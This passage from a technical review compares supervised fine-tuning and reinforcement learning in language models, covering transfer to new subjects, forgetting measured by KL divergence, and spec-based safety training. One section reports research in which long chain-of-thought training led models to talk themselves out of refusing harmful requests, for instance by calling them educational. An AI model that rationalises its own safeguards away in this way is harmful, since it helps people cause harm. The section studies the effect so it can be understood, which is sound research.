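| 2 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

In their main results, GPQA-Diamond rises from 44.1 to 63.3 percent and LiveCodeBench from 37.5 to 55.1 percent. (They give two different base scores for GPQA-Diamond, 44.1 and 41.8, but the gain is large with either.)

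A separate run that ended after one epoch reproduced the weak transfer in earlier work. The LiveCodeBench score rose by less than five points, GPQA-Diamond barely changed and IFEval fell by about ten points. A learning rate one-fifth as large gave worse results, with IFEval falling to 40.5, close to the score of Huan and colleagues' SFT models. A developer who saw only these results would have concluded that SFT on mathematics does not transfer.

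The lowest point came after a quarter of an epoch, and the reasoning scores had passed their starting level by the end of the first epoch. Later epochs mostly improved reasoning further and restored the IFEval score. Unfinished answers may also explain part of the dip. Ren and colleagues cut off answers at 32,768 tokens, so an average of 23,300 tokens suggests that many answers reached the limit. They print an answer from half an epoch into training in which the model repeatedly identifies its approach to a geometry problem as failing, but continues with it until it runs out of space. By the end of training, the model solves the same problem by a second method, finds its own arithmetic error and corrects it.

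Ren and colleagues also tested whether the later epochs helped because the model saw the same examples again or because it trained for more steps. With 640 update steps and a batch size of 32 in both cases, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 46.8. This looks like the opposite of the card game and the biology tasks, where OOD performance peaked early in SFT. Ren and colleagues argue that long chains of thought are harder to learn than short answers, which could explain why repetition helped. But scores fell on most benchmarks, including mathematics, when SFT ran for 16 epochs with a learning rate that was twice as high and never decreased.

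Longer SFT also improved reasoning on new subjects in other model families, but instruction following did not always recover. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B rose from 31.6 to 50.2 percent on GPQA-Diamond but fell from 55.2 to 42.3 on IFEval. InternLM2.5-20B roughly doubled its GPQA-Diamond score and lost about four points on IFEval.

### What the examples contain

Training length was only one of the conditions. Ren and colleagues kept the eight-epoch schedule and changed the examples. One dataset had the same questions and final solutions as before but without the long CoT that preceded each solution. Another, NuminaMath, had the same questions with short human-written solutions, some of which skipped steps. A third replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It closely resembles the card game in Chu and colleagues'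 experiments, and its examples included a long CoT from Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the results were:

| SFT examples | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long CoT | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, CoT removed | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long CoT | 91.5 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

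Training on NuminaMath lowered the model's scores on all four benchmarks, even the mathematics test. Researchers often use this dataset to study SFT, so some of the poor generalization they report may be due more to the data than to the method.

Ren and colleagues compare NuminaMath with the dataset that had its CoT removed, and attribute the damage to the quality of the solutions. But the solutions also came from different sources. People wrote one set, and a model from the same family as the student wrote the other, so the second set was probably closer to what the student would have written. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites a result that fits this alternative explanation: chains of thought paraphrased by a language model could work better than manually constructed ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

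The Countdown result is more surprising because Countdown teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, yet training on it raised MATH500 scores by nearly 14 points and improved results in science and programming. It also helped more in these subjects than training on a varied set of mathematics problems without the CoT. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned procedures such as trying an approach, checking it and going back when it fails, and could then use them elsewhere. The comparison supports this, although part of the benefit may come from learning to write more before committing to an answer.

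Countdown, an arithmetic game, also shows that training data on one subject can teach a skill that is useful in others. Science questions count as out-of-distribution after training on Countdown, but the habit of checking one's work helps with both.

### Weaker models copy the length

The same examples helped weaker models much less. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models of different sizes on the long-CoT mathematics data. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, dropped slightly on MATH500, from 58.9 to 56.2 percent, and more on GPQA-Diamond, from 14.3 to 9.4 percent. After training, its answers to the science questions still averaged about 28,000 tokens, compared with 9,000 for the 14B model. In one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check them until it reached its length limit.

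To see what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two trained models gave to each token in 11 long training examples. The 14B model gave higher probabilities mainly to words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of approach. The two models were much closer on ordinary calculation steps. The small model seems to have learned the style of careful reasoning but not when to change its approach.

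Ren and colleagues report that the 1.7B model's score rose from 22.0 to 33.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question, and from 41.8 to 59.4 on HaluEval. These results are a little better than their description of the model's gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark.

Model size does not fully determine which models benefit. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but was weaker at mathematics before training, and training on Countdown raised its MATH500 score by less than one point. Comparing SFT and RL on a weak base model could therefore make SFT look worse than it would on a stronger one. The results of RL also depend on the starting model, as they did in the card game.

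### More reasoning, fewer refusals

Training on harmless mathematics also made the models comply with harmful requests more often. Ren and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests, and had GPT-4.1 rate each final answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack. They also used a set of phrases to detect answers in which the model's reasoning led it to comply, for example by concluding that the request was for educational purposes.

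| Qwen3-14B-Base | Successful attacks | Answers with self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| SFT, CoT removed | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| SFT, long CoT | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The two SFT datasets had the same questions and final solutions, so the long CoT must account for most of the increase. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to look for ways around obstacles in mathematics problems, then treated its own reluctance to help as another obstacle. The rise in self-justification fits this explanation but does not prove it. Greater ability might also explain part of the increase, since a model that writes longer and more complete answers can reach a rating of 5 more often without being any more willing to help.

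These were base models that had not been trained as assistants, so their refusals came from pretraining. The experiment cannot show whether the same SFT would remove refusals that a developer had deliberately taught. But it does show that transfer can be harmful, because the examples that improved science and programming also made the model less safe.

### The comparison with RL in the same study

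Ren and colleagues mainly studied SFT, but they also ran GRPO on the same questions with the same base model, batch size and number of updates:

| Benchmark | Base | SFT, long CoT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 19.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 51.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 44.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 65.9 |

SFT did better on all five, but the RL run was probably a weak one. It raised the AIME 2024 score by only five points, whereas Huan and colleagues' RL run raised the same base model's score from 13.0 to 55.7. Ren and colleagues warn that they did not match total computation and that GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. SFT also had the advantage of training on answers from a stronger model.

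The comparison shows that gains from both methods can transfer to other subjects. Even this weak RL run improved scores in science, programming and general knowledge without lowering the IFEval score. Ren and colleagues did not report a HEx-PHI score for the RL model, so we don't know whether RL on the same questions would have made the model less safe.

### As many answers as RL

Hou and colleagues corrected for the number of answers per question, since their RL runs sampled eight and SFT usually uses one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics questions. RL raised the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.7 to 50.9, and its average on 12 general reasoning benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

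For SFT, the answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the model that Hou and colleagues had just trained with RL, or from a mixture of both. The table shows the average on the 12 general benchmarks, where RL scored 43.8:

| Amount of SFT data | Qwen3-14B's answers | RL model's answers | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| As many answers as RL sampled (about 138,000) | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

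With one answer per question, SFT matched RL in mathematics but not on the general benchmarks. When the SFT data matched RL only in the number of correct answers, about 39,600, SFT scored slightly below RL. Adding about 98,600 wrong answers raised SFT to the level of RL. The larger dataset worked best when 90 percent of its answers came from the RL model and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B.

Imitating wrong answers may have helped because many of them were useful examples despite containing a mistake. Hou and colleagues had two language models check samples of the wrong answers, and the models rated the reasoning at least mostly correct in 82 to 91 percent of cases. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones, the average was 43.4, no better than before.

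The larger dataset also means more training, so a control used about the same computation but fewer distinct answers. Three passes through the 39,600 correct answers did worse than one pass through the full set. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repeating a small dataset worked better than a single pass through a large one. Their long chains of thought may have differed so much from what the base model usually wrote that it needed several passes to learn them. The RL model's answers were probably closer to what Qwen2.5-7B already wrote, so there was less to gain from repetition.

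The evidence supports only a tie between SFT and RL, although Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize better. The best SFT mixture leads RL by 0.6 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone. They trained each model once, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, RL scored 42.5 and the best SFT mixture, this time half and half, scored 42.6.

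### Lost reasoning or the wrong answer format

Part of the original gap between SFT and RL may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. The SFT model trained on one answer per question from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro. Guessing among ten options would give about 10 percent, so the model probably failed to give its answer in the form that the scoring program expected. Hou and colleagues did not test this, but the base model's score also suggests a formatting problem. They measured Qwen2.5-7B at 9.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, while Ren and colleagues got 34.8 percent from the same model when they prompted it to put the letter of its answer in a box.

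MMLU-Pro and a related test, MMLU-Pro+, together make up a sixth of the general average. Leaving them out changes the one-answer comparison considerably:

| Qwen2.5-7B | All 12 benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, RL model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |

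RL's lead over SFT on its own answers shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.6. Its lead over the mixture almost disappears, even though SFT used only one answer per question. Hou and colleagues give only averages for the larger datasets, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of more data came from the same two tests.

The problem also affects the evidence for RL. RL raised the MMLU-Pro score by 36.5 points, but the gain is only about 11 points when measured from the 34.8 percent that Ren and colleagues found for the base model. Four benchmarks account for almost 90 percent of RL's total gain: MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Pro+, ACPBench and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The base model scored below 24 percent on each of them. On the other eight, RL improved the average by less than two points. RL on mathematics may have taught the model more about finishing its reasoning and stating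 an answer clearly than about other subjects. That is still useful, and RL seems to have taught it better than SFT on a small dataset did, but it is narrower transfer than the averages suggest.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues offer a different explanation for the benefit of more answers. Most answers to a mathematics question use a few common methods, so a small dataset may miss the rare methods, which a model may need for unfamiliar problems.

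Qwen3-32B labeled the methods in each answer and found 138, from symmetry arguments to the pigeonhole principle. A method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset. The RL model's dataset covered 101 methods with one answer per question and 132 with eight. Models trained on the larger datasets used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ and solved more questions with them.

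The researchers then built an SFT dataset from answers that used only the most common methods, which made up 80 percent of all uses. On MMLU-Pro, the resulting model used rare methods 455 times, compared with 550 for the model trained on ordinary data. The number of correct answers that used rare methods fell much more, from 108 to 40. This shows that training data affect which methods a model uses. It is weaker evidence that rare methods caused the better overall scores, partly because answer format probably distorted the MMLU-Pro results.

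Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about a very simple model. Each question has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different solution methods, and the prompt contains a clue to each. The SFT data use one answer often and the others rarely. The OOD test shows only one of the clues, so only the matching answer is correct. In words, the theorem makes three claims that hold when $K$ is large:

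- After RL, the model almost always gives the correct answer, whichever clue appears.
- After SFT, the model does equally well if the answer it needs made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to that question.
- If the answer made up at most $1/K$ of them, the SFT model gives it no more than half the time.

This is because SFT strengthens each answer in proportion to how often it appears, while RL rewards all correct answers equally. If $K=100$, for example, the thresholds would be about 22 percent and 1 percent, and the theorem does not cover the range between them.

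SFT could never satisfy its condition for all 100 answers, because at most four of them could each make up 22 percent of the data. The condition depends on an answer's share of the data, not the number of times it appears. Sampling eight answers per question instead of one catches some methods that a smaller sample would have missed, but on average it does not change each method's share. The theorem therefore gives a better reason to balance the methods in an SFT dataset than to make the dataset larger.

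The claim about RL depends on the simple model starting with no preference among the correct answers, and on training with the exact average reward instead of sampled answers. A pretrained model already prefers some methods, and ordinary RL samples those most often, which is one way that RL can narrow a model's outputs. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the answers sampled during RL covered 137 of the 138 methods, so little had disappeared from the data as a whole. But this doesn't mean that the model learned them all equally well, as the simple model does in the theorem.

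### Where the best SFT data came from

The main weakness in Hou and colleagues' case against RL is that their best SFT data came from a model already trained with RL. When SFT used the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B alone, it reached 36.7, a gain of 2.9 points over the base model, while RL gained 10 points. More data closed the gap only when most of it came from the RL-trained model. The experiment shows that training on the SFT loss doesn't prevent a model from generalizing, but it doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

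Hou and colleagues suggest that the RL model's answers worked better because they were closer to what the base model would write. That may be right, but those answers also reflected whatever the model had learned from RL. Hou and colleagues did not test SFT on a large set of correct answers from the base model, which would help separate the two explanations.

Ren and colleagues provide the better evidence that SFT can transfer without any RL on the student model. Their training examples came from Qwen3-32B, and their best model improved by more than 17 points in science and programming. Hou and colleagues trained for one epoch at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and Ren and colleagues also found poor transfer under those conditions. Qwen3-14B's answers might therefore have worked better with longer training. The student model also matters. Training only on Qwen3-14B's answers left Qwen2.5-7B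 7.1 points behind RL, but left the newer Qwen3-8B-Base 2.8 points behind.

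## Why reinforcement learning disturbs a model less

Hou and colleagues suggested that an RL-trained model's answers made good SFT data because they were close to what the student model would have written. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why RL damages a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does. They argue that the more training moves a model's answers away from its original ones, the more the model forgets, and that RL moves them less because it trains the model on answers it already gives.

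### New skills and old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires writing correct calls to outside software. They also trained OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in simulation. For RL, they trained the language models with GRPO and OpenVLA with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that weights each attempt by its reward. The reward depended only on success or failure, and they used no KL penalty. The answers used for SFT in mathematics and chemistry came from two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

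To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. A model can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so they plotted new-task accuracy against performance on the old tasks for dozens of training runs with each method. They fitted a curve to the best trade-offs each method reached.

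As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the old tasks stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also repeated SFT on chemistry with larger models, at 7B and 14B. These started with better general abilities but also lost a substantial part of them in reaching high accuracy.

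### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. This required hundreds of complete training runs, so they built a small test with images. They first trained a simple network to recognize items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

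Given an image of a digit, the network answers with a digit, which counts as correct if both are even or both are odd. Many different mappings from images to answers are therefore perfectly accurate. SFT taught the network an arbitrary one, such as answering 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while RL rewarded any correct answer.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. A single curve fitted both SFT and RL. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, where an $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit:

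| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in the network's weights | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, KL(original ‖ trained) predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71. This measure could be useful to developers because it requires only prompts from the new task, not a list of every ability the model might lose. But a good fit across training runs does not show that a larger KL divergence causes forgetting.

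They also checked a claim that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. In their runs, the share was small because they had stored the weights in a low-precision number format, which rounded away many of RL's small updates. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the model and performed the same.

### An example with three answers

Suppose the original model answers a question with A 60 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 30 percent. A and B are correct, and C is wrong. A simple form of on-policy training samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. If the model learns exactly this filtered distribution, it gives A with probability $0.6/0.7 = 6/7$ and B with probability $1/7$. Its distance from the original is

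$$\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \tfrac{6}{7}\ln\frac{6/7}{0.6} + \tfrac{1}{7}\ln\frac{1/7}{0.1} = \ln\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 0.36 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. If the model instead learns to imitate a teacher who always writes B, the distance is $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ nats. Both models are perfectly accurate. A teacher who always writes A would cost only $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$ nats, so SFT moves a model far only when the teacher's answers are unusual for that model.

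Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no perfectly accurate policy is closer to the original than the filtered one. Let $p$ be the original policy, $p(S)$ its probability of answering correctly, and $p_S$ the filtered policy. For any policy $q$ that is always correct,

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_S) + \ln\frac{1}{p(S)}.$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q = p_S$. In the example, imitating the teacher who writes B adds $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ nats to the unavoidable 0.36. The unavoidable part grows as the original success rate falls, reaching 4.6 nats at a success rate of 1 percent, so even RL must change a model a lot to make it reliable at a task it almost never gets right.

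*RL's Razor* uses the opposite order of KL divergence, KL(old ‖ new), in its forgetting measure. In the example, this is infinite for both new models, because the old model sometimes answers C and the new ones never do. If the filtered model still answered C 1 percent of the time, its divergence would be about 0.78. An imitator that gave A and C 1 percent each would have a divergence of about 3.25, so the filtered model would be closer to the old model in this order too.

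RL reaches the closest policy only under ideal conditions. The proof allows each training step to fall slightly short of the best fit to the filtered distribution, but only if these errors add up to a finite total over training. It also assumes a mathematical family of policies that generally excludes neural networks. Ordinary RL takes small gradient steps, and their errors may not shrink fast enough. Suppose each answer has one adjustable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. A's score then starts rising six times as fast as B's, because A is six times as likely. By the time C falls to 1 percent, A is at about 96 percent and B at 3 percent. KL(new ‖ old) is then about 0.38 nats, still far below 2.30. RL can therefore keep a model close to its starting point while narrowing its choice among correct answers.

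### Teaching nearby answers with SFT

If distance from the original model causes forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its examples are close to the model's existing outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with the digit network. First, they calculated, for each image, the perfectly accurate distribution of answers closest to the network's original distribution, then ran SFT on answers drawn from it. This network forgot less than the RL-trained one. Second, they ran SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and the result matched RL on both the new task and the old one. Forgetting therefore depended more on the answers the network learned to give than on the training algorithm.

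Neither control used a language model. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest equivalent. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. Models trained by SFT on answers produced during a GRPO run learned slightly less than models trained by GRPO and forgot only slightly more.

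In another of their experiments, "Self-SFT", they sampled five answers per prompt from the original model and trained it on the correct ones. After Self-SFT on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on a much larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. This result is harder to explain because, by the argument above, training on the model's own answers should disturb it about as little as possible.

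Training a model on its own answers doesn't guarantee that it will stay close to the original. Self-SFT ended with a KL divergence of 39.3 nats from the original model, against 4.1 for GRPO. SFT may have made the answers in the dataset far more likely than they were under the original model, even though that model wrote them. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but Self-SFT then failed to match its earlier accuracy on the new task, even after more epochs.

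### Fresh answers

Chen and colleagues largely solved this problem with "Iterative-SFT", which samples new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch and again keeps only the correct ones. In tests on IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way had similar or higher accuracy on the new task than with SFT on the larger model's answers, and they forgot little or nothing.

A developer can therefore get much of RL's advantage in retaining earlier abilities without sampling new answers at every step. However, Iterative-SFT still needs a checker to filter the answers, so it is close to a simple form of RL.

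RL preserves old knowledge even though it tends to concentrate a model's outputs. Chen and colleagues studied this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model could represent only one peak, RL lost slightly more of its overlap with the old peak than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64). When the model had two peaks, RL moved one toward the new task and left the other almost untouched, while SFT took probability from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. RL also began to forget when the new task was far from both of the model's starting peaks.

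*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for a model with two peaks, one for old behavior and one for new. SFT on new-task data alone eventually removes all the probability from the old peak, and mixing in old data prevents this. RL barely disturbs the old peak, but part of this advantage comes from the analysis including the old behavior in RL's target distribution.

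### Negative examples and selective updates

RL also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which plain SFT does not. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this explains why RL forgets less by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. 1–0 Reinforce, which learns from the model's own correct answers and ignores the wrong ones, had about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of good and bad answers, was more like SFT. Training against wrong answers was therefore unnecessary for RL's better retention, and it didn't prevent forgetting when the answers came from another model.

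Chen and colleagues' results with REINFORCE point the same way. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, REINFORCE does not directly push wrong answers down. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, where a negative loss means the model improved on the other tasks:

| Training task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
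|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

The clearest comparison is on MMLU, where REINFORCE learned almost as much as SFT and forgot nothing. On Countdown, REINFORCE learned so little that its lack of forgetting is weaker evidence.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the theory about negative examples to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The June 2026 version of that paper instead proposes that reinforcement learning disturbs the model less because GRPO gets no training signal from prompts that the model always or never solves, whereas SFT keeps pushing the model toward the example answer.

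Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, on seven tasks in a row. Accuracy on each task ended an average of 10.4 points below its best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, which was not one of the seven, the score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 after SFT and rose to 48.3 after GRPO. Removing the KL penalty lowered GRPO's average accuracy on the seven tasks by only half a point, but training became unstable and the researchers had to restart it several times.

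Two of their own results are hard to reconcile with selective updates. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points when they removed prompts that the model could not solve in a few attempts, though these prompts should have been irrelevant or harmful. They also tested ReMax, an RL method that compares a sampled answer with the model's most likely one and makes no update when both score the same. The model trained with ReMax lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when it reasoned before answering, but gained one point when it answered directly.

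The study also did not control for how much each method learned. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, SFT reached 62.2 percent and GRPO only 41.3 percent. GRPO may have been stable partly because it learned less, although GRPO matched or beat SFT on most of the other tasks.

### Leaving out hard examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, also start from the fact that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from an example when all its answers score the same, but they use this to try to explain performance on unfamiliar inputs. They sampled eight answers to each training example and called the example easy if all eight were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They suspected that RL generalizes better than SFT because RL learns mainly from the medium examples.

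They trained models that accept images to name the object in a photograph. The OOD tests used artistic versions of the objects (ImageNet-R) and photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A). A separate experiment trained models to find the object that a phrase describes, with two further OOD tests. The last column averages all four:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | OOD average |
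|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 59.1 |
| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 61.1 |

(The paper prints 62.1 for the last average, but the four scores average 61.1.)

Removing the hard examples, which made up only 13.5 percent of the data, put SFT ahead of GRPO on average. Training on hard examples alone lowered the ImageNet-R score by 14 points. With the smaller 3B model, however, GRPO stayed ahead on both OOD tests of finding objects. The hard examples also cover what the model most needs to learn, and SFT without them scored about two points lower on the ID test.

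The difficulty explanation overlaps with the one based on KL divergence. Each photograph has only one accepted label, so every perfectly accurate model gives the same answer. If the original model gives that label a probability $p$, a new model that is certain of it has a KL(new ‖ old) of $\ln(1/p)$ nats on that photograph, which is 0.7 nats when $p$ is 50 percent and 4.6 nats when it is 1 percent. Dropping the hard examples therefore also removes the ones that would move the model furthest from its starting point. Lu and colleagues did not measure KL divergence, but they found that hard examples produced the largest gradients during SFT, which fits both explanations.

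### Replications and failures in 2026

Later work mostly confirms that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but it does not confirm that KL divergence on the new task explains the difference. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between this divergence and forgetting, so divergence accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but among the SFT models, a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. The correlation is a demanding test because it combines tasks whose divergences ranged from less than 1 nat to more than 1,200.

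Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that RL retained more than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and identified the attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) that the original model used for the task. The RL model kept about 68 percent of these heads and the SFT model 52 percent. But their RL run started from the SFT model, so RL may have repaired damage from SFT instead of avoiding it. They also measured KL divergence on the old tasks, whereas the claim in *RL's Razor* is about KL divergence on the new task.

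The strongest challenge comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They point out that Lai and colleagues tested retention on datasets released two to seven years before the model. The model may have seen similar material in pretraining, which would make those abilities easier to keep. When Luo, Wang and colleagues trained models on a sequence of five newer tasks, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, standard RL caused severe forgetting of earlier tasks.

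Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task can predict forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. What matters is how much the model's answers change on the old tasks. They prove that if rewards on an old task range from 0 to 1, the average reward can fall by at most

$$\sqrt{K/2},$$

where $K$ is the average KL(old ‖ new) over complete answers to that task's prompts. With $K = 0.02$, the model can lose at most 10 percentage points. Once $K$ reaches 2, the bound allows a total loss and says nothing useful. A large divergence permits forgetting but does not require it, so Rojas Nunez and colleagues' result is compatible with the bound.

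Robotics provides more evidence that on-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models that learned tasks one after another forgot little with RL and a great deal with SFT. However, models trained with RL also forgot when the researchers skipped large-scale pretraining or trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. Lai and colleagues trained all the weights and still saw little forgetting, so the effect of doing so may depend on the model or the task. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an older case, in which RL on the 2022 Video PreTraining model collapsed without a KL penalty. The model's developers blamed forgetting.

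SFT can also do well when its examples come from a model similar to the one being trained. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used examples from Qwen3-32B to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The trained Qwen model scored higher than the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Forgetting was much broader in Gemma, whose own answers presumably resembled the examples less.

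### Retention and success in new conditions

Staying close to the original model can't produce a new ability, because a model that learns nothing also has a KL divergence of zero and forgets nothing. It helps on unfamiliar inputs when the original model could already handle them and training might damage that ability. In Chu and colleagues' text navigation task, for example, the shared starting model already performed well under the changed rule, and SFT destroyed that ability. But retention can't explain RL's large improvement in new cities, because the starting model failed on most of those routes.

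Moving far from the original model can also improve performance on new subjects. When Ren and colleagues used SFT to train a model on long chains of thought, its science scores improved greatly and its answers became about nine times as long. They did not measure KL divergence, but such a large change in length implies a large divergence. The same training also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

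A drop in a retention score can also come from a change of format rather than lost ability. After SFT on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on the general instructions in AlpacaEval fell from 41.6 percent to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0 percent. The SFT model probably answered ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for deeper changes by comparing their models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change in how the paragraphs relate to one another, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. On their tasks, at least, SFT changed more than the answer format.

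Lai and colleagues warn that a model that retains its abilities can also retain its biases and unsafe behavior. If a model already complies with some harmful requests, it will probably still comply with them after RL on chemistry questions.

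## Teaching models principles and testing them as agents

Training that barely changes a model cannot by itself make it honest or safe, so developers have to teach good conduct and then rely on it in situations they did not foresee. Two studies compared SFT and RL for this purpose and reached different results. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found that RL made reasoning models safer than SFT did when users made harmful requests. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) found that SFT did as well as RL or better when they tested models as agents, meaning systems that act over several steps with tools such as email.

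### A model that writes its own dilemmas

SIGMA starts from a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and why. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, adapted their spec largely from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Their spec has eight sections, which cover topics such as human oversight of AI, honesty and helpfulness. Qwen3.6-27B, the model they were training, then wrote the training problems, graded the answers and learned from the grades.

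The problems come in pairs of requests that differ in one fact, such as whether someone has authorized an action. In one version the model should help, and in the other it should decline, limit its help or check first. For each request, Qwen also writes a rubric, a list of things that a good answer must do. A program accepts a pair only if the rubrics fit the spec and separate a good sample answer from bad ones. Qwen must also fail at least one of the two requests, which removes easy problems. This produced 7,137 pairs.

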